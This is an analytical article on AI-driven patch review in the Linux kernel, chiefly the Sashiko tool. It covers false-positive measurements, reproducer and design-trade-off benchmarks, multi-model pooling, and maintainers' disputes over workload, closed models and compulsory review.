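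Lin and colleagues ran a stricter test of their review system, FLINT, which turns old mailing list discussions into rules and gives the relevant ones to an LLM. They used only data from after January 2025, the training cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, their strongest model. This left just 21 pairs of a faulty patch and its repair. Zhou and colleagues used patches from 2025 and 2026 and acknowledged that their models might have been trained on the discussions. Since all the review tools in their main comparison used the same model, any such exposure should affect the ranking less than the scores.

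### Harm from wrong comments

Every patch in Gushchin's set had a bug, so the test can't show what Sashiko does with a patch that has none. In the LWN comment *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) argued that this leaves out a serious kind of harm. A developer who believes a wrong comment may change correct code, though people tend to assume that false positives only waste time. If Sashiko caught half the bugs in the patches it reviewed, but its other comments led developers to add twice as many, the kernel would be worse off.

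Another commenter, Paf, thought this was overblown. In Paf's experience, Sashiko's reviews sometimes expressed doubt about correct code, often because the code was hard to read, but had never confidently reported a bug that wasn't there. Confident mistakes are the most likely to persuade a patch's author, so if they are rare, most of the danger goes away.

Netdev's experience partly supports iabervon, though. In April, Kicinski wrote that people were reacting to Sashiko's public reviews before a maintainer had checked them, "often incorporating incorrect feedback". He didn't say whether any of these changes had introduced a bug that reached the mainline. A maintainer would have had a chance to catch such a bug in the next version, but that would have meant more reviewing.

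### How many comments are wrong

Gushchin considered false positives much harder to measure than missed bugs. Counting missed bugs only requires comparing reviews with known fixes, but confirming a false positive requires someone who knows the code to establish that there is no bug, which might take hours for a locking problem. Based on limited manual checks, the Sashiko documentation puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range" and says most of those cases are in a grey zone. Gushchin said in March that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or found too many unimportant problems.

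Kicinski's estimate for netdev is lower. He judged that reviews in the Linux 7.0 cycle were "completely wrong or not worth reporting" about 13% of the time. He got this figure by "eyeballing" graphs in NIPA, so it is an experienced maintainer's rough reading of real data, not a count. It also applies only to the netdev AI bot as it was that winter, which by design left out problems that existed before a patch. Sashiko, which netdev began using in the next cycle, reported those problems, and its reviews also included questions about code where its analysis was uncertain. Its false-positive rate on netdev could easily have been higher, and Kicinski reported in April that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews.

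Error rates in other tests were well above 20%. In Tabba's small test, about half of Sashiko's findings were wrong. Lin and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen FLINT reports and found that 7 (35%) were wrong. Of 20 reports from the same LLM without the rules, 11 (55%) were wrong. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues counted a report as right only if developers had already fixed or discussed the problem, so some of the "wrong" reports may describe real bugs that nobody has noticed.

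Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* describes an argument between Stoakes and Andrew Morton, another memory management maintainer. Morton put Sashiko's hit rate on actual bugs at about 60%, and Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews, not of comments. The same analysis found 466 comments in 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If 60 out of 100 such reviews had one correct comment each, only 60 of about 230 comments would be right, or 26%. The real share was probably higher, since some reviews must have had several correct comments, but it can't be calculated from Morton's figure.

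Accuracy figures also depend on how people count correct comments about old bugs. Kicinski wrote that most of the bugs Sashiko found on netdev were unrelated to the submission. On the memory management list, the analysis found that only 9% of comments were about existing problems, while 72% were about the patch and 12% about how the patch interacted with existing code. The two lists may differ because netdev has a lot of old drivers. But the analysis counted a comment as being about an old bug only if it used a phrase such as "pre-existing". Sashiko doesn't always label old bugs as such, so 9% is probably too low.

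About four in five reviews had none of those comments, and in the rest they took up 28% of the text on average. The same old bugs almost never kept turning up, though the author had suspected they would. In 16 subsystems with at least five reviewed patches each, only one pair of comments was nearly the same, and both were about similar patches from the same person.

Some developers who receive the reviews rate them lower than Gushchin does. In March, Stoakes thought the false-positive rate had to come down "a fair bit" before Sashiko emailed its reviews to the memory management list, although he also planned to fix bugs it had found in his own patches. In *Stop false review statements*, a developer who objected to Sashiko's Reviewed-by lines complained of its many false positives and misleading comments. These are impressions, and someone who has just had to disprove a comment may overestimate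 how common such comments are. Gushchin's limited checks could have missed some false positives, because someone who doesn't maintain the code may accept a plausible mistake.

### Reproducing the bugs

One way to check a review without relying on opinion is to make the reported bug happen. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) presents ReproCue, a tool that reads an AI review and tries to write a program that triggers the failure. For the leak in `load_table`, such a program might imitate a card that repeatedly presents a bad table until the kernel's leak detector reports the lost memory.

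ReproCue triggered a failure that matched the review for 49 of 100 recent AI reviews, compared with 10 and 9 for two older tools. A failure matched only if it passed through the functions the researchers expected from the review. The researchers sent the 49 results to the maintainers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34.

This is the best evidence so far that many of the comments are right. Of the 100 reviews, 49 described a failure that really occurs. Some of the other 51 may also be right, because a real bug can need a particular network card or an interruption at exactly the right moment, as the traffic-shaping bug did. So 49% is a minimum for this set. It doesn't measure the precision of individual comments, and it wouldn't apply to comments about naming or documentation, which can't cause a crash.

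The same researchers followed a month of emails from Sashiko and from syzbot, Google's service that runs syzkaller and reports the crashes. Developers replied to 21.2% of Sashiko's emails and confirmed a bug in 9.3%. The figures for syzbot were 19.5% and 16.4%. The 9.3% doesn't measure Sashiko's precision, since an author can correct a patch and post the next version without answering the bot. But the two services got replies about equally often, and a reply to syzbot was nearly twice as likely to confirm the bug. The most likely reason is that syzbot reports a crash that has already happened, while Sashiko's reports contain reasoning that somebody has to check.

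### Versions per series on netdev

Kicinski's report on the 7.0 cycle gives another possible measure of the reviews' effect. The average patch series went through 2.24 versions, up from 1.96 in the previous cycle. Kicinski thought this supported the feeling that code had become harder to merge because AI was catching more problems, especially in error paths. The average for patches posted on their own fell slightly, from 1.37 versions to 1.32.

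The two results may be compatible. A series has more code for an LLM to comment on, and with several patches there is a better chance that at least one needs changing. But the figures can't separate the effect of AI reviews from other changes that winter, because every submission got an AI review and there was no comparison group. The cycle included the Christmas break and had 20.9% fewer commits. A few people also repeatedly reposted large series, which raises the average regardless of who reviews them. Even if AI reviews did cause the increase, the average doesn't distinguish extra versions that fixed real bugs from those that accommodated false positives.

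The length of the period counted also affects the average number of versions. In netdev (2026), which covers the twelve months to 29 March, the average series had 2.41 versions. In netdev (2025), which covers a single month ending on 21 December, the average was only 1.28. Authors can't have changed their habits that much, so a one-month count probably misses the versions they posted before or after it. Kicinski's cycles also vary in length. His 6.19 report came 61 days after the previous one, and his 7.0 report came 72 days after that. The extra days could explain a little of the rise for series, but they should also have raised the average for single patches, which fell.

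The 10% rise in versions between the 6.18 and 7.1 cycles doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because 7.1 also brought many more newcomers. Kicinski did see a direct effect on some people's review scores, which were low because they kept having to repost new drivers. He attributed the reposting to "the depth of the AI reviews". Netdev could have measured the effect properly by running the AI on every series and withholding the reviews for a random half, but maintainers might reasonably refuse to ignore known bugs for an experiment.

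### Questions of design

Most of these figures are about finding bugs, which is only part of reviewing. Lin and colleagues sorted a sample of replies to memory management patches from 2015 to 2025 by main subject. Design accounted for 40% of them, style for 11.8%, and bugs or security for 8.2%. Most of the rest were routine messages, such as adding someone to the discussion. A tool that found every bug could therefore still leave most of the discussion to people.

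Zhou and colleagues tested how well AI tools find design trade-offs in patches. In one example, a patch has to clear a huge page, a large block of memory, before a program can use it. Two kernel functions can do this. One can clear the memory faster, and the other pauses regularly so that the processor can do other work. Both are correct, and the better choice depends on how the machine is set up. The researchers collected 79 such trade-offs that human reviewers had raised about 72 patch series, and asked several AI tools to find them.

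Sashiko, using GPT-5.6 Luna, had the best overall score among the existing tools, with a detection rate of 36.3% and a precision of 15.1%, counting partial matches as half. The researchers' own system, DesignLore, which looks up how developers settled similar questions in the past, had a detection rate of 41.1% and a precision of 18.9%. LLMs did the grading, but their scores closely matched those of two people on a sample of 100 pairs.

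The researchers credited a finding only if it matched a trade-off that reviewers had discussed at the time, so a sensible point that nobody had raised counted as a mistake. They had also asked Sashiko to look for trade-offs, which isn't its normal job. The low precision therefore doesn't mean that 85% of Sashiko's ordinary comments are wrong. The detection rate is easier to interpret. Sashiko missed most of the design questions that experienced developers thought worth raising. Because so much of the list's discussion is about design, a patch with a clean AI review still needs a person to look at it.

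### Why two reviews of the same patch differ

Zhou and colleagues also ran Sashiko on the same patches with other models, using the same instructions and procedure. It found 22.8% of the trade-offs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 50.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, so its accuracy depends on the model. The 53% figure from March was for Gemini 3.1 Pro and may not hold for netdev's copy, which was running on Claude in April.

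Even the same model gives different reviews of the same patch from one run to the next. An LLM writes one token at a time, and the program running it normally picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. A small difference early on can change the rest of the review. In one run, the LLM might begin by looking up `read_table`, discover that it can fail and report the leftover memory. In another, it might begin with the new `return` line and report the leak. In either run, it could then stop, as if that were the only problem. Kicinski described this haphazard searching in February.

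Different models differ more consistently. Their makers train them on different data and in different ways, so one may have learned a kernel convention that another hasn't, or may tend to look up more code before reaching a conclusion. In April, for example, Kicinski noticed that Gemini was good at spotting misuse of the DMA API. Running Claude again might not help much with those bugs if Claude doesn't recognise the mistake. In the email to Kharat, Kicinski wrote that the Gemini and Claude copies of Sashiko "find different things".

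A second run helps more if the LLM misses different bugs each time than if it keeps missing the same ones. Suppose there are 100 bugs and each has a 50% chance of being found in any one run. One run would find about 50, two runs together about 75 and three about 88. But if the LLM always found the same 50, more runs would add nothing. A single run finds 50% of the bugs in both cases, so Gushchin's 53% isn't enough to work out how much a second run would add. Real reviews are somewhere in between, since patch authors do get new comments on unchanged code.

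A published score based on the best of several runs can also be higher than what a maintainer would get. Lin and colleagues ran each system ten times on every test case and used the best attempt for their main detection score. This fairly measures what a system can do, but a patch author doesn't know which of ten reviews is best.

### Combining two models

Netdev has the budget for several models, so it has to choose what to do when they disagree. With two models, the simplest rules are to keep everything that either reports or only what both report. The table below uses invented numbers for a set of patches with 100 bugs. Each model finds 50 of the bugs and makes 20 false comments. The two models share 30 of the bugs they find and 4 of their false comments.

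| Rule | Real bugs reported | False comments | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 50 | 20 | 50% | 71% |
| Pool both models' findings | 70 | 36 | 70% | 66% |
| Keep only shared findings | 30 | 4 | 30% | 88% |

Pooling finds 20 more bugs, but somebody has to read 106 comments instead of 70. Keeping only the shared findings removes most of the false comments but also loses 20 of the 50 bugs one model would have found alone. A maintainer with little time might prefer the shared findings, while an author checking a patch before posting it might want the whole pool.

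The benefit of agreement depends on the models making different mistakes. If both relied on the same wrong note in Mason's prompts and shared 15 false comments instead of 4, only 30 of their 45 shared findings would be real bugs. That is a precision of 67%, slightly worse than using one model.

A third method is to pool the findings and have a model check each one against the code, preferably a different model from the one that reported it. If this check kept 63 of the 70 real bugs and 12 of the 36 false comments, the detection rate would be 63% and the precision 84%, both better than with one model. These numbers are also invented, and a poor check could throw out as many real bugs as false comments. But the example shows how extra models could reduce hallucinations without discarding a bug just because only one model found it.

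Checking costs more because the second model also has to look up the code. Zhou and colleagues paid about 10 cents per review to run Sashiko with GPT-5.6 Luna. At that price, even several passes per patch would be cheap. Netdev uses frontier models, which usually cost more.

### Do several models eliminate hallucinations?

Kicinski claimed in August that using several models eliminates "some hallucinations". If he is right, something must be comparing or checking the models' findings, because pooling them alone would add the second model's hallucinations without removing any of the first's. The checker could be another LLM, or a maintainer who is more suspicious of a problem that only one of three models reported.

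Kicinski hasn't publicly explained which it is. The extra pass he wanted in April was a "sweep to coalesce the results", which could simply mean that an LLM merges three reports of the same leak into one comment. That would save reading time without making any comment more accurate. A pass that also rejected weak findings would fit the August claim better, and Sashiko already has a similar step within a single review.

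Netdev has not published a measurement of the gain either. The claim is still plausible, because Kicinski reads many of these reviews, he claimed only "some" improvement, and models from different companies are unlikely to invent all the same details. Nobody outside netdev can tell whether the share of wrong comments fell from 13% to 10% or to 3%, or how many reports of real bugs disappeared along with them. Netdev might be able to use the graphs behind the 13% figure to make a rough comparison before and after the change, although newer models would also have improved the results.

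A better test would have one model and then several review the same patches, with maintainers marking each comment as right or wrong. When Gushchin announced Sashiko, he asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits", which would make the marking easier. Any bug that a model reported in one of those commits would be a false positive, so nobody would have to investigate it. Such commits are hard to find. A commit that has gone ten years without a fix is a good candidate, but it is probably in the model's training data, and it could still contain a bug, since AI reviews keep finding old ones.

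## How maintainers have received the reviews

Most kernel developers who have publicly discussed AI review agree that it finds real bugs. They disagree about who should filter out the wrong comments, whether patch authors must answer all of them, and whether the kernel should rely on models owned by a few companies.

Many of the angriest remarks about AI are about patches, not reviews. On 2 July 2026, Starovoitov (2026), in *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, complained about people who let an AI tool find a supposed bug and write the fix, then sent the patch without much thought. He estimated that three out of four such patches were wrong, and they took up maintainers' time. But Alexei Starovoitov is a maintainer of BPF, one of the first subsystems to use AI review, and in March he had suggested that Sashiko always send its BPF reviews to the patch's author and the BPF list.

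Krzysztof Kozlowski, another maintainer, wrote on social.kernel.org that reading an LLM's answers to his review comments wasted his time. He found such answers too long and too polite, and he had no interest in talking to a contributor's LLM through the contributor. Someone then asked about Sashiko, which was reviewing patches on the devicetree list (devicetree files describe hardware to the kernel). Kozlowski replied that Sashiko was different because it was labelled as an LLM, so he could read its comments or ignore them.

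### Kicinski's support and his worry

In February, Kicinski wrote that on balance AI "catches a lot of valid issues", especially in error paths like the early return in `load_table`. He wanted the reviews to go beyond coding mistakes and typos and also check whether patches used the kernel's internal interfaces correctly. In April, although the extra work was bothering him, he thanked Gushchin for "awesome work" on Sashiko.

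His main concern was that AI reviews would discourage human ones. He didn't explain how, but it could easily happen. New reviewers often start by catching simple mistakes, and if an AI has already reported the leak in `load_table`, a newcomer who spots it has nothing to add. Some of those newcomers would have gone on to learn how to judge a driver's design, which AI reviewers still do poorly. Netdev gives lower priority to companies that review too little, but that doesn't help keep volunteers who review out of interest.

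In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) reported that most of the developers he had exchanged views with found the number of false positives acceptable. He thought that checking an AI review took about as much effort as answering a maintainer's, and that maintainers have false positives too: "we just call them questions instead". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his recent patch series, including a few small bugs.

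### The argument over making Sashiko compulsory

Lorenzo Stoakes replied to Gushchin's announcement the next day, 18 March. He thanked Gushchin and called Sashiko "very useful as an additional tool", but found it much noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude. He was already checking the website and expected the reviews to improve quickly, so his later objections were not a rejection of AI review.

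The argument began the following day, in replies to a patch series by Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* that tidied up a complicated function for handling huge pages. Andrew Morton, who led memory management, complained that he would merge a series and then see Sashiko's questions about it half a day later. He first proposed giving authors 24 hours to read the AI review and perhaps prepare a new version. Two days later, he wrote that he would not accept a series that Sashiko had failed to apply to its copy of the kernel. Authors would also have to resolve or "convincingly" refute every question Sashiko raised.

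Morton's first rule was "don't add bugs". He argued that if half of Sashiko's reports were right, that was plenty to justify the time people spent checking them, and that merging less code would be worthwhile if it had fewer bugs. He searched his emails about Sashiko's reviews and counted 22 where the patch's author had agreed to change something and two where the author saw no need. The count is encouraging, but authors had a strong reason to agree with comments forwarded by the person who decided whether to merge their patches.

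Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series. Two of them failed to apply in Sashiko, although they applied to the memory management tree. He didn't see how an author could be responsible for that. Stoakes also listed problems with requiring an answer to every comment:

- A newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to satisfy hallucinations until a reviewer told them to stop.
- Sashiko's advice might contradict a human maintainer's.
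- Another run might raise new questions, so that a series never settled.
- Morton might leave a series out without its author realising until the merge window.

Many comments were also so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered. Judging them would fall to the sub-maintainers, who look after parts of memory management under Morton and were already overloaded.

Pedro Falcato, another developer in the discussion, supported Stoakes and thought Sashiko should stay optional unless it was better than the maintainers. He found it "almost insulting" that memory management didn't require the approval of its human experts but would now require an AI's. Morton said he had studied the data and that, apart from a few special cases, very little unreviewed code reached the mainline. Falcato replied that this was thanks to the diligence of Morton and the reviewers, and that no written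 rule guaranteed it.

According to *A new era for memory-management maintainership*, an LWN summary reposted by LinuxBot, Morton announced on 21 April that he would begin stepping away from the job. This made Falcato's point more important, because without a written process, Morton's successors would have to work out for themselves what he had been checking. There is no sign that the argument over Sashiko led to his decision.

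Gushchin didn't support Morton's full demand either. He thought it unreasonable to make patch authors address every comment, because an LLM can give different answers each time, but fair to expect answers to those rated critical or high. He also told Stoakes that a system that found every bug would be "pretty attractive" even if 20% of its comments were wrong. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that. He argued that human reviewers usually become more reliable and earn others' trust as they keep reviewing, while Sashiko could go on generating useless work for as long as somebody paid for the tokens.

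Stoakes's proposal was similar to Gushchin's. He wanted sub-maintainers to use Sashiko as a tool, consider only critical and high-rated comments, and act on those only if they could confirm them without much work. The main difference was that Gushchin expected patch authors to address the serious comments, while Stoakes wanted someone with expertise to confirm them first. Stoakes also suggested adding buttons to Sashiko's website for marking comments as right or wrong, which would have been an easy way to collect the evidence on false positives that Gushchin said he needed.

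Morton's strict rule is not known to have become policy. In late April, he was still sending patch authors links to Sashiko's reviews and asking whether the comments were useful. Matthew Brost, a graphics developer, replied that Sashiko's "batting average" was about .500, meaning it was right about half the time. That figure would have been familiar to both Morton and Stoakes, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough because Morton was mostly concerned about bugs in the kernel, while Stoakes was concerned about the hours it would take to find them.

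### How subsystems differ

Subsystems have mostly made their own arrangements for handling the reviews. Theodore Ts'o described a trial by the developers of ext4, a widely used file system, who first had Sashiko's reviews sent only to the patch's author and the maintainer. By May, people were satisfied with the false-positive rate, and Ts'o said they would ask for copies to go to the whole ext4 mailing list.

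Before Sashiko had an email service, SeongJae Park, who maintains DAMON, forwarded its complete reviews to the list and then replied to them, even when the patches were Park's own. In *[PATCH 0/2] Docs/admin-guide/mm/damon*, Park explains that with this "odd workflow", somebody else could check the comments first and save Park time. One recipient found the forwarding confusing, and Park apologised and offered to leave out anyone who didn't want the emails.

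| Subsystem | What its developers did or wanted | Reason or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| BPF | Reviews go to the author and the BPF list | Keeps traffic off other lists |
| ext4 | Tried reviews privately, then requested them for the whole list | Satisfied with the accuracy |
| DAMON | The maintainer forwarded reviews and answered them publicly | Lets others help with checking |
| Netdev | Maintainers try to screen the comments first | Wrong comments mislead authors |
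| Memory management | Sub-maintainers resisted compulsory answers | Too much noise and too little time |
| Devicetree | Kozlowski reads or ignores the reviews | They are clearly labelled |

Smaller groups of experts may find it easier to accept unfiltered reviews, because almost every reader can spot a wrong comment. Netdev has many newcomers, who are much more likely to follow bad advice. But this doesn't explain everything, since BPF is also busy and was among the first to accept the reviews. The preferences of one or two maintainers probably matter a lot.

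No subsystem is known to have stopped AI review of its patches completely. A maintainer who dislikes the reviews can refuse the emails, but can't stop authors from reading the reviews on the website.

### Objections to closed models

In May, Kozlowski objected to recording Sashiko's reviews in the kernel's permanent history. He said the analysis of a "completely closed-source tool" would mean nothing to him when he looked at a commit a year later. Gushchin answered that only the model was closed, and that another model could replace it.

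Ts'o compared Sashiko to Intel's zero-day bot, an automatic testing service whose code was closed. Apart from some grumbling in the bar at conferences, developers had been grateful for the bot, because its reports were useful and Intel was paying for very expensive hardware. Laurent Pinchart considered the comparison backwards, because Intel's closed program ran open tools, such as compilers, while Sashiko is an open program that runs a closed model. He suggested comparing Sashiko to Coverity, a commercial code checker that Ts'o had also mentioned.

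Pinchart's distinction matters in practice because anyone can rerun a compiler and get the same error, while a developer can't be sure of reproducing an LLM's review, and the company may withdraw the model. But once a comment points to the missing `kfree` in `load_table`, a person can confirm the leak without Gemini by reading the function, just as they would check a colleague's comment.

Gushchin had tried running a compressed, lower-quality model on his own laptop, a Framework 13, which processed perhaps a few hundred tokens per second. He put the average Sashiko review at 3.5 million tokens with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would take more than three hours at 300 tokens per second. It might take even longer, because Ts'o found that speed surprisingly high for a laptop.

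A subsystem with proper servers could do much better, so model quality may matter more than hardware. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Sashiko found more design trade-offs with a DeepSeek model than with the closed models they tried, and DeepSeek has generally let people download its models. If that result also holds for ordinary bugs, the objection to closed models will become easier to address, though someone will still have to pay for the servers.

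### Torvalds's July post

In July, Gushchin complained that some developers had a "very anti-LLM position in general", which he thought was undermining Sashiko's goal of making maintainers' work easier. Torvalds replied that Linux was not "one of those anti-AI projects", according to The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork*. He said he would "absolutely put [his] foot down as the top-level maintainer" on this, and that those who disagreed could fork the kernel (start their own version of it) or "just walk away".

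Torvalds called AI "clearly a useful" tool, though he acknowledged that this had been less obvious a year earlier. He admitted that it could be painful because it made work for maintainers and found embarrassing bugs. He wrote that nobody had to use it, but that he would "very loudly ignore" people who tried to talk others out of it. In the passages The Decoder quotes, he defends AI tools in general but doesn't assess Sashiko's accuracy or tell any subsystem to adopt it, which leaves much of the argument between Morton and Stoakes unresolved.

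The post was consistent with what Torvalds had said before. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him calling AI "just another tool, guys" in November 2025, though he said it would make some people a lot of money and change society. By September 2026, he was describing his own use of LLMs in kernel work. He had also complained in May that the fifth test version of Linux 7.1 contained too many trivial changes at a stage meant for stability. Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reviews had prompted some of them.

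A critical blog post, *AI in Linux* (2026), answers Torvalds on several points. It argues that developers who dislike AI could once avoid using it to write patches, but are now increasingly expected to respond to comments from Sashiko or a similar tool. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to use AI, because developers on netdev can't opt out of having an LLM read their patches, even if they never run one themselves.

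The post also argues that forking Linux is impossible in practice, because nobody could keep up with the official version or replace its contributors' knowledge. With almost 19,000 changes in a single release, that is hard to dispute. People who want different rules therefore have to persuade the existing project. Torvalds had said that the kernel was about technology and not a "social warrior" project, but *AI in Linux* points out that he also chose its licence to influence how companies behave.

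Its remaining objections are to AI companies, which it blames for higher hardware prices and energy use. It also argues that Linux lends its reputation to Google and others by using their models. It accepts that Sashiko's reviews may offer "a lot of good insights", so better accuracy wouldn't change its conclusion. Kernel reviews are a tiny part of the world's AI use, and stopping them would hardly affect energy demand or the price of memory. The argument about reputation is stronger, because many other projects pay attention to what Linux does.

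### The charge against Meta

In his August message, Kicinski called the LLM budget a "glimmer of hope" for maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed". A commenter on social.kernel.org compared this to a protection racket, writing that "slop-purveyors" had brought the kernel a "slop-based solution". Another called Linux "a Meta project". In a different discussion there, someone blamed corporations for the flood of bad contributions and said that volunteers and overworked maintainers had to review them.

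The charge of running a protection racket fits Meta poorly, because a racket collects money from its victims and Meta is giving money to netdev. It better fits the companies that sell AI models, since they can earn money from both the people who generate patches and the people who review them. Those companies may not have planned this, but they do gain from the extra work.

How much blame the sellers of AI tools deserve also depends on the kind of work AI has created. They can fairly take some blame for useless AI-written patches, which maintainers would not have had to read without AI. They can take much less when an AI tool finds a real bug in a twenty-year-old driver, because the bug was already there and an attacker might have found it first. Torvalds's remark about embarrassing bugs applies to this second case.

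Ts'o's defence of Sashiko also partly answers the complaint about Meta, because kernel developers have long accepted expensive computing from companies that depend on Linux. But if Intel had switched off its testing service, people would have kept writing roughly the same patches as before, whereas contributors would still have their AI tools if Meta stopped paying for AI reviews, and netdev would face the same large volume of patches with less help reviewing them. Meta's sponsorship therefore deserves more caution than the older kind, even if the company's motives are ordinary.

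### The workload of 2026

In April, Kicinski asked Torvalds to delete old networking code. He wrote that the code had to "find a dedicated owner or get deleted" for there to be a chance of surviving the "LLM-pocalypse". The article *Linux 7.1* reports that Torvalds merged the request, which removed 138,000 lines covering six whole subsystems that hardly anyone had used for years.

The deleted code was only about a third of one percent of the kernel, but old code without a maintainer can create a lot of work. People and AI tools keep finding bugs in it, someone sends a fix, and a networking maintainer who has never used the hardware has to judge whether the fix is right. Deleting the code ends that work permanently. AI review had added to it, because Sashiko kept reporting old bugs on netdev.

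The growth continued after the deletions. *Linux Networking Still Seeing "Significantly Bigger" Pull Requests Due To AI*, a Phoronix item reposted by LinuxBot, describes networking fixes for Linux 7.1 that were larger than usual for so late in the cycle. Test versions normally shrink as a release approaches, but Torvalds called the sixth test version of Linux 7.2 huge and thought it had more commits than any other sixth version in years. The seventh had more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, according to a count reported by TechRadar.

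Torvalds called this the "new normal" and attributed many of the fixes to reviews by AI tools. He probably didn't mean only services like Sashiko, since TechRadar explains that the tools were looking for bugs in code already in the kernel. That work can overlap with patch review, as it did with Kicinski's traffic-shaping fix, but the large test versions are not good evidence that reviewing new patches doubled anyone's work.

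By November, Torvalds was a little more hopeful. He attributed the large size of the second test version of Linux 7.4 partly to "various AI fixes" and partly to code he had been too busy to merge earlier. But Starovoitov had told him that BPF's fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports, which Torvalds said "sounds lovely if true". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that he thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

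Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes BPF as having more AI-written fixes than bug reports. The Torvalds quotes are about how quickly fixes were arriving, and don't show that AI wrote them. Either way, this is good news about the number of unfixed bugs, but not necessarily about the maintainers' workload. Somebody has to review each fix, so maintainers can be busiest while the backlog is shrinking.

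### Whether AI review saves time

An AI review takes time to check, but a correct comment can save time later. Suppose, for illustration, that a maintainer spends 10 minutes checking each comment and that each correct one saves 30 minutes of later work. The reviews then save time overall if more than a third of the comments are right. Over 100 comments, the maintainer would save about eight hours if half were right and lose about four if only a quarter were.

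A real bug that reaches the mainline can easily take more than 30 minutes to deal with, because someone has to report it, find the cause, write a patch, get it reviewed and perhaps copy the fix to older kernels. Most of that work is done by people other than the sub-maintainer. A sub-maintainer who spends an evening checking comments may save someone at another company a week of work, but have less time for the next patch. Morton could therefore be right that AI reviews are worth it for the kernel, even if Stoakes is right that they make a sub-maintainer's job harder.

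In the spring, AI review almost certainly added to the work of netdev's maintainers, who were spending about half their time trying to disprove its comments. The reviews were still valuable, since many of the other comments were right. Stoakes found Sashiko useful enough to consult when reviewing other people's patches, even while he argued against Morton's rule. Reading a tool's suggestions when they might help is much less work than having to answer all of them.

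The effect since August is less clear, because using several models should produce fewer wrong comments but also find more real bugs. No maintainer has published the hours spent on reviews before and after the change. Kicinski called the bigger budget a glimmer of hope, not a solution. The best guess is that it helps netdev find more bugs but doesn't yet save its maintainers much time.

The savings would probably be largest if authors ran the reviews before posting. In March, Morton also thought Sashiko would be much better if people used it privately, though he added that people still forget to run checkpatch.

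### Stoakes steps back

In November, Stoakes gave up part of his reviewing. He wrote to the kernel mailing list that AI-generated series had left him unable to offer reviews "except in those areas I maintain". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". He kept the areas he maintained, although that headline suggests he left memory management altogether. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux : un vétéran jette l'éponge* reports more precisely that he left several posts as a reviewer.

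Stoakes told The Register, a technology news site, that he wanted his inbox to be "less horrendous" and that AI was part of the reason. At first he had seen AI-generated work once a week, then daily, and then it made up half of what he saw in review, as Slashdot also reports.

No one blames Sashiko or any other AI reviewer in these quotes. Stoakes had warned in March that compulsory AI reviews would mean more work for sub-maintainers, but the reason he gave in November was the number of AI-generated patches. AI reviews may have contributed indirectly, since some of those patches probably fixed bugs that an AI reviewer had found, and others may have gone through extra versions because of AI comments. He didn't give figures for either.

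AI review had not reduced the work enough to keep Stoakes, either. An LLM can report that a patch series leaks memory, but someone who knows the subsystem still has to decide whether the kernel needs the series. That is often the hardest question about an AI-generated patch, particularly when the sender hasn't thought about it. With Stoakes reviewing less, other memory management developers will have to answer it more often, with one fewer expert to help them check the AI reviews.
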